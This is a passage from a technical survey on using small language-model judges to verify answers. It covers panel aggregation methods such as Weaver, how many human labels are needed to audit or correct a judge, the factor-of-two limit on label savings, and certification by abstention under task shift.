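Zhao, Shin and colleagues (*CARE*, 2026) tested a related approach on panels of 11 to 20 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They assume that the judges' scores reflect both an answer's true quality and hidden influences that affect many judges, such as a preference for long answers. Their method first separates direct links between individual judges from panel-wide influences. It then splits the panel-wide influences into separate factors and scores each answer by the factor that represents quality. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by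 up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores.

The scores alone don't show which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues normally choose the one that accounts for the most shared variation, because they assume that quality should affect every judge while other influences are weaker or affect only some. This assumption could fail for small judges on a hard subject. If none of them can tell whether an answer is right but all of them respond to fluent writing, the strongest shared factor will be fluency. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the assumption is in doubt.

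### Weaver

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used agreement for a different purpose, to choose the best of many answers to the same question. Their system, Weaver, combines the verdicts of language-model judges with the scores of reward models.

Weaver first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and converts them to yes-or-no votes. It drops judges that give nearly the same verdict every time, unless almost all the answers are correct or almost all are wrong. It then finds the true positive and true negative rates that best reproduce how often each judge votes yes and how often each pair of judges agrees. Finally, it uses these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct and picks the answer with the highest probability.

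In that last step, a "yes" from a judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), and a "no" multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / TNR. For a lenient judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 35% of wrong ones, a "yes" multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, while a "no" divides them by 7. Weaver can therefore give a lenient judge's rare rejections much more weight than its approvals.

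The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If a judge's "yes" multiplies the odds by 7.5, it raises a 50% chance that an answer is correct to 88%. Adding a second judge that always votes the same way would raise it to 98%, although the second vote adds no information. This overconfidence matters less for choosing among answers than for estimating accuracy, because the choice is still right if the best answer ranks first.

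In the test with small models, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 100 answers to each question, and every judge had at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often, in percent, each method chose a correct answer.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU, college subjects | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 49.8 | 28.3 | 64.1 | 46.6 |
| Most common answer | 69.0 | 30.5 | 72.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of ten reward models | 70.2 | 22.1 | 73.9 | 49.4 |
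| Weaver | 80.0 | 47.1 | 85.7 | 67.2 |
| At least one of the 100 is correct | 99.2 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 96.8 |

Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. The last row overstates how much room for improvement remains on the three multiple-choice tests, because 100 attempts will usually include the right letter by luck. With Llama-3.3-70B as the solver and judges of up to 72 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% of OpenAI's o3-mini with a single attempt.

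Weaver needs some labels, though fewer than ordinary training. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used answer keys for about 1% of the test questions, or 5 to 10 questions per benchmark, to estimate the share of correct answers and set the cut-offs for converting scores to votes. They also used the benchmarks' training questions to exclude reward models that did no better than chance. In one test with the larger models, Weaver averaged 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Another table in the paper lists 87.5% with labels for 1%, so it is unclear how many labels the best results required.

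The agreement data did make those few labels more useful. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1% of the labels to fit the judges' weights directly by logistic regression, accuracy was 70.5% on MATH-500 and 55.9% on GPQA. Weaver reached 90.4% and 67.1% with the same share of labels. Removing judges with near-constant verdicts raised Weaver's average from 79.4% to 85.2%. Such judges can appear accurate merely because they agree, as three judges that always say yes would.

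Running more than 30 judges on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from the question and answer. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and, by their estimate, cut the computation for judging by 99.97%. But they trained a separate model for each benchmark, on 80% of its questions, and tested it on the rest. With only 5% of the questions for training, the small model chose a correct GPQA answer 42.6% of the time, no better than taking the solver's first answer (42.9%). A user with a new task would have to run the full panel on many of its questions before the small model could replace it.

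### Choosing judges under a cost limit

If extra judges mostly repeat one another, it may be better to run fewer. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends choosing a panel's size based on how many human labels are available to calibrate it, because each added judge creates more vote patterns for those labels to cover. Three yes-or-no judges can produce 8 patterns, and nine can produce 512.

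*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) selects the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge with four times the variance of another but a tenth of the cost is the better choice, because averaging several of its scores gives a more precise estimate for the same money. The choice is hardest when noisy judges are cheap, because the products are then similar and the method must first spend more of its budget comparing the judges. Averaging reduces only random errors, so a cheap judge that consistently favours wrong answers would remain wrong at any budget.

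Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, tested a system that chooses between two small judges, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, for each answer as it arrives. It combines the chosen judge's score with the share of the solver's other answers to the same question that agree with the answer being judged. It accepts answers with high combined scores, rejects those with low ones and sends the rest to a trusted checker. It also sends the checker a few of the high- and low-scoring answers to detect and correct its mistakes.

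On MATH, the two judges' scores were almost useless for catching errors, averaging 0.83 to 0.84 even for wrong answers. When Hajihashemi and Shen used each judge alone with an earlier method of setting cut-offs, the smaller one accepted 77% of wrong answers and the larger one 58%. The combined system accepted 16% of wrong answers and rejected 19% of correct ones, at about 31% of the cost of checking everything. Part of the improvement may come from agreement among the solver's answers rather than from switching between judges.

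This system learns from labels throughout, since it consulted the checker on 15% to 25% of answers across the four tasks. For MATH and TriviaQA, the checker was GPT-4o, so the error rates on those tasks measure disagreement with a larger model and exclude any mistakes that GPT-4o shares with the small judges.

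## How many labels it takes to audit a judge

A judge's verdicts on 10,000 answers show what share the judge accepted, but not what share were correct. Agreement among several judges can sometimes be used to estimate the share that were correct, under assumptions that small judges probably violate. Having people label a sample of the answers is more dependable. The number of labels needed depends on how good the judge and the solver are, and on whether the operator wants an average over all the answers or a guarantee about the ones the judge accepts.

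### From acceptance rate to accuracy

Let θ be the solver's accuracy, TPR the judge's true positive rate, and FPR its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts (1 minus the true negative rate). The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

A = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives

θ = (A − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

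Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a solver's answers and has a true positive rate of 0.9. If it accepts half of the wrong answers, the solver's accuracy is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 50%. If it accepts 30% of them, the accuracy is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. Both cases produce the same 70% acceptance rate, so collecting more verdicts would not distinguish them.

A judge's uncorrected acceptance rate can be higher or lower than the solver's true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its acceptance rate equals the solver's accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. The rate is too high for weaker solvers and too low for stronger ones, so differences between solvers look smaller than they are.

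The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. In one condition, the smallest model tested in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 78.6% of wrong answers. Its two error rates added up to 0.908, which implies that it accepted about 87.8% of correct answers. Its acceptance rate would therefore be only 9 points higher for a solver that is always right than for one that is always wrong, so an error of one point in that rate would shift the estimated accuracy by 11 points.

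### When labels alone do better

To estimate the two rates, someone has to label a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30% of the answers, which is what it would accept if every answer were wrong. The interval is narrow partly because accuracy can't fall below zero. If the solver were right half the time, an equally narrow interval would take about 640 labels with the same judge.

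Those labels could also give an estimate without the judge, as the share of sampled answers that are correct. A third option is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the judge's acceptance rate on the large set and adds accuracy minus the acceptance rate in the labelled sample. If the judge accepts 84% of all the answers, and 82% of a sample in which 89% are correct, the estimate is 84 + (89 − 82) = 91%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

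The table shows roughly how many labels each method needs to estimate a solver's accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. It assumes the judge from the example (90% and 30%), a random sample of the solver's answers and unlimited verdicts.

| Solver's accuracy | Labels alone | Rogan-Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 640 | 240 |
| 90% | 138 | 435 | 105 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs more labels here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be worthwhile, and even then it helps only for solvers whose accuracy is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test, although both benchmarks measure preferences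 rather than correctness.

### Reusing labels from another solver

The Rogan-Gladen correction is more attractive when the labels already exist. It uses only the judge's two error rates, so it still works if the new solver is more or less accurate than the one whose answers people labelled, as long as the error rates stay the same. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the labelled sample and the new answers differed in accuracy, but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not.

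But Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's error rates often change with the solver. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison between two solvers, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
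|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from one solver | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from each solver | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, labels from each solver | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better solver, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (TPR minus FPR of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). The same error occurred with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. Using labels from each solver removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better solver but exaggerated its lead.

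Mistral Large is far bigger than the judges considered here, so small judges are unlikely to be safer. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between TPR and FPR separately for each solver before sharing labels, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

### Bounds instead of exact rates

An operator who doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly may still be able to put limits on them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how to turn those limits into limits on the quantity being estimated. In the earlier example, where the judge accepted 70% of answers, suppose its true positive rate is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its false positive rate is between 0.3 and 0.5. The solver's accuracy must then be between 44% and 73%. This range is wide, and only better knowledge of the judge's error rates can narrow it.

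*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) builds such limits into the estimate. Its method searches for the combination of solver accuracy, TPR and FPR that best explains a small labelled set and a large set of verdicts, while keeping TPR and FPR within given intervals. In principle the intervals could come from any source, but the current version derives them from the labelled set, so the method still needs labels.

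The bounds reduced mean squared error modestly, by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't sort the answers into groups, which is roughly what 10% more labels would do. When Shen and colleagues also sorted answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the error fell by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. In one of their tests, where a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, checked a classifier of toxic comments, the reductions were about 9% and 23%.

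Wrong bounds introduce an error that remains however many answers the judge marks. They can still be worth using when there are few labels, because they keep the estimate from varying widely, but the method does better without them when there are many. If the solver is usually right, the bound on the true positive rate matters most, because most of the answers are correct.

### The factor-of-two limit

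Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the solver it evaluates, no statistical correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

The theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the solver's answers. It applies to yes-or-no verdicts, labels on a random sample of answers, and methods that are unbiased (right on average) and do not use the content of the questions.

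The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that the most any such method can gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone, and PPI++ reaches this limit. They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the theorem's assumptions, so each label is worth at most two.

An example shows why the correlation is so low. Suppose a solver gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge gets 90 of its 100 verdicts right. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. In the best case, it rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It is still right 90 times, but ρ is 0 and its verdicts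 save no labels.

With fresh labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the labels alone in large samples only if ρ² is above 0.5, so it never does under the theorem's assumptions.

Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges on MMLU, counting an answer as accepted if it matched the judge's own. With a judge's help, each label was worth less than two labels used alone, often far less, except when the judges marked the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, the figure came close to two for some solvers when GPT-4 was the judge. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

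The limit is tighter still if the solver gets right every question the judge would, and some others. On two-option questions, each label is then worth at most 1.125. Raw verdicts can also rank such solvers in the wrong order. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 two-option questions. One solver knows those 80 and 10 more, and another knows all 100. The first gives the same answer as the judge on 90 questions, because they share 10 mistakes, while the perfect solver matches the judge on only 80, so the raw verdicts rank the perfect solver lower.

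The theorem applies to a small judge of a strong solver. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 35% of wrong ones, much like the judges in JudgeBoard. The judge's verdicts are right 89% of the time, but with them each label is worth only 1.12 labels used alone. If the judge instead rejects 17% of wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's mathematics, each label is worth 1.02. An operator who planned to label 500 answers would save about 55 labels in the first case and 11 in the second.

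The limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than solving, or where a specialised judge has been trained on plentiful data from the task. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the solver, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues also let a judge give probabilities instead of yes or no. This helped in every case, but each label was still worth less than two when the solver was the stronger model.

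### Certifying the verdicts a judge accepts

An operator who monitors a system may care less about its average accuracy than about the answers that reach users. The operator can let the judge abstain by setting a threshold on its confidence and passing only the answers that score above it. The operator then uses labels to certify how often those answers are wrong.

The simplest case requires 59 labels. If 5% or more of the accepted answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 at random and finding no error would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. So 59 accepted answers without an error support the claim that fewer than 5% are wrong, with 95% confidence. In general, the number needed is

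log(δ) / log(1 − α)

rounded up, where α is the error rate to be ruled out and δ is the accepted risk of being mistaken. Ruling out 1% instead of 5% takes 299. A single error among the labelled answers raises the requirement for 5% from 59 to 93.

These numbers assume that the operator fixed the threshold beforehand. If the operator instead tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best, a poor threshold is more likely to look good by chance, and a standard correction for this raises the number of labels needed from 59 to 117. Only answers that the judge accepts count toward these totals, so an operator who is still choosing a threshold will also label many answers that end up rejected.

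In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) applied this idea to small judges without reference answers. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B marked answers to 2,000 factual questions from each of four sets. If a judge was unsure, it searched the web and tried again, and if still unsure, it abstained. With a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of the TriviaQA answers without a search. Badshah and colleagues report that the judges stayed within the permitted rate and that searching let them rule on many more answers.

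The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches for the pair that accepts the most verdicts, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the search. The guarantee limits how often accepted verdicts are wrong, not how many of the solver's mistakes the judge misses. A judge that confidently marks every answer correct would meet a 20% error target whenever the solver is right more than 80% of the time.

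With plenty of labels, such methods can come very close to their target error rates. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used 1,000 labelled pairs to calibrate judges of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters that chose the better of two answers. With a target of 10%, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. The guarantee holds on average over many possible labelled samples, which is weaker than holding with a stated confidence for the sample the operator has.

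### Why small samples rarely produce a certificate

Few people with a new task have 1,000 labels. Balaji (2026) tested smaller numbers in *Certified by Abstention*, released in October. Seven open models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems, and the study used about 37,000 graded solutions in total. Balaji scored the solutions using the solver's token probabilities or hidden states, rather than a judge's written verdicts, and trained the scoring methods on a separate set of labelled problems.

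Each model had 67 to 158 labelled problems for calibration. The procedure tried up to 20 thresholds and issued a certificate if it could show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted solutions was below a target. The table uses a modest target of three quarters of the solver's error rate, or 12% for a solver that is wrong 16% of the time. The last two columns show how often the procedure issued a certificate over 1,000 random splits of the data.

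| Solver | Calibration problems | Solver's error rate | Token probabilities | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 22.0% | 61.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 22% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

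When a third kind of score is included, 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score produced a certificate in at most 10% of splits. On average, the procedure accepted 5% of solutions. With a fixed target error rate of 5%, it accepted almost none, because it needed at least 104 accepted solutions without an error, and four of the seven models had fewer than 104 problems for calibration.

When the procedure rarely issues certificates, each one is also weaker evidence than the 90% confidence suggests. That figure counts every abstention as a success, because accepting nothing produces no mistakes. If the procedure issues a certificate in only 5% of cases, all of those certificates could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. In one simulation, Balaji found that the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of cases and that 69% of those were wrong, though mostly by a small margin.

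Fixing the thresholds in advance, and starting with one that accepts enough solutions to be certifiable, raised the average share of splits with a certificate from 10% to 28%, and the share of solutions accepted from 5% to 16%. To improve further, the operator needs more labels or a better score. Balaji simulated a solver that is wrong 16% of the time, with a target of 12%. When the score had an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 labelled problems produced a certificate in most cases, and about 500 were enough to accept half the solutions. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 were not enough to accept half. Many of the label-free signals described earlier have AUROCs in this range or lower.

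### When the task changes after calibration

All these guarantees depend on new answers resembling the labelled ones. Balaji took the scores and thresholds from GSM8K and applied them unchanged to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles, in 72 combinations of model, task and score. In 45 of these, the solver's error rate on the new task was above the certified target, and in 40 of those 45 the error rate among accepted answers was also above it. In the other 27 combinations, the solver's error rate was not above the target, and neither was the error rate among accepted answers.

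The certificate therefore held where the new task was easy enough that the filter was unnecessary. In the median case, the filter barely reduced errors, and the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the solver's overall error rate on the new task. For a solver that was wrong 30% of the time, about 28% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

Changing how answers are chosen can invalidate a certificate even when the task stays the same. Balaji had two of the models write 32 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. In three of the four cases with enough certificates to measure, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on solutions chosen in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the procedure then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions.
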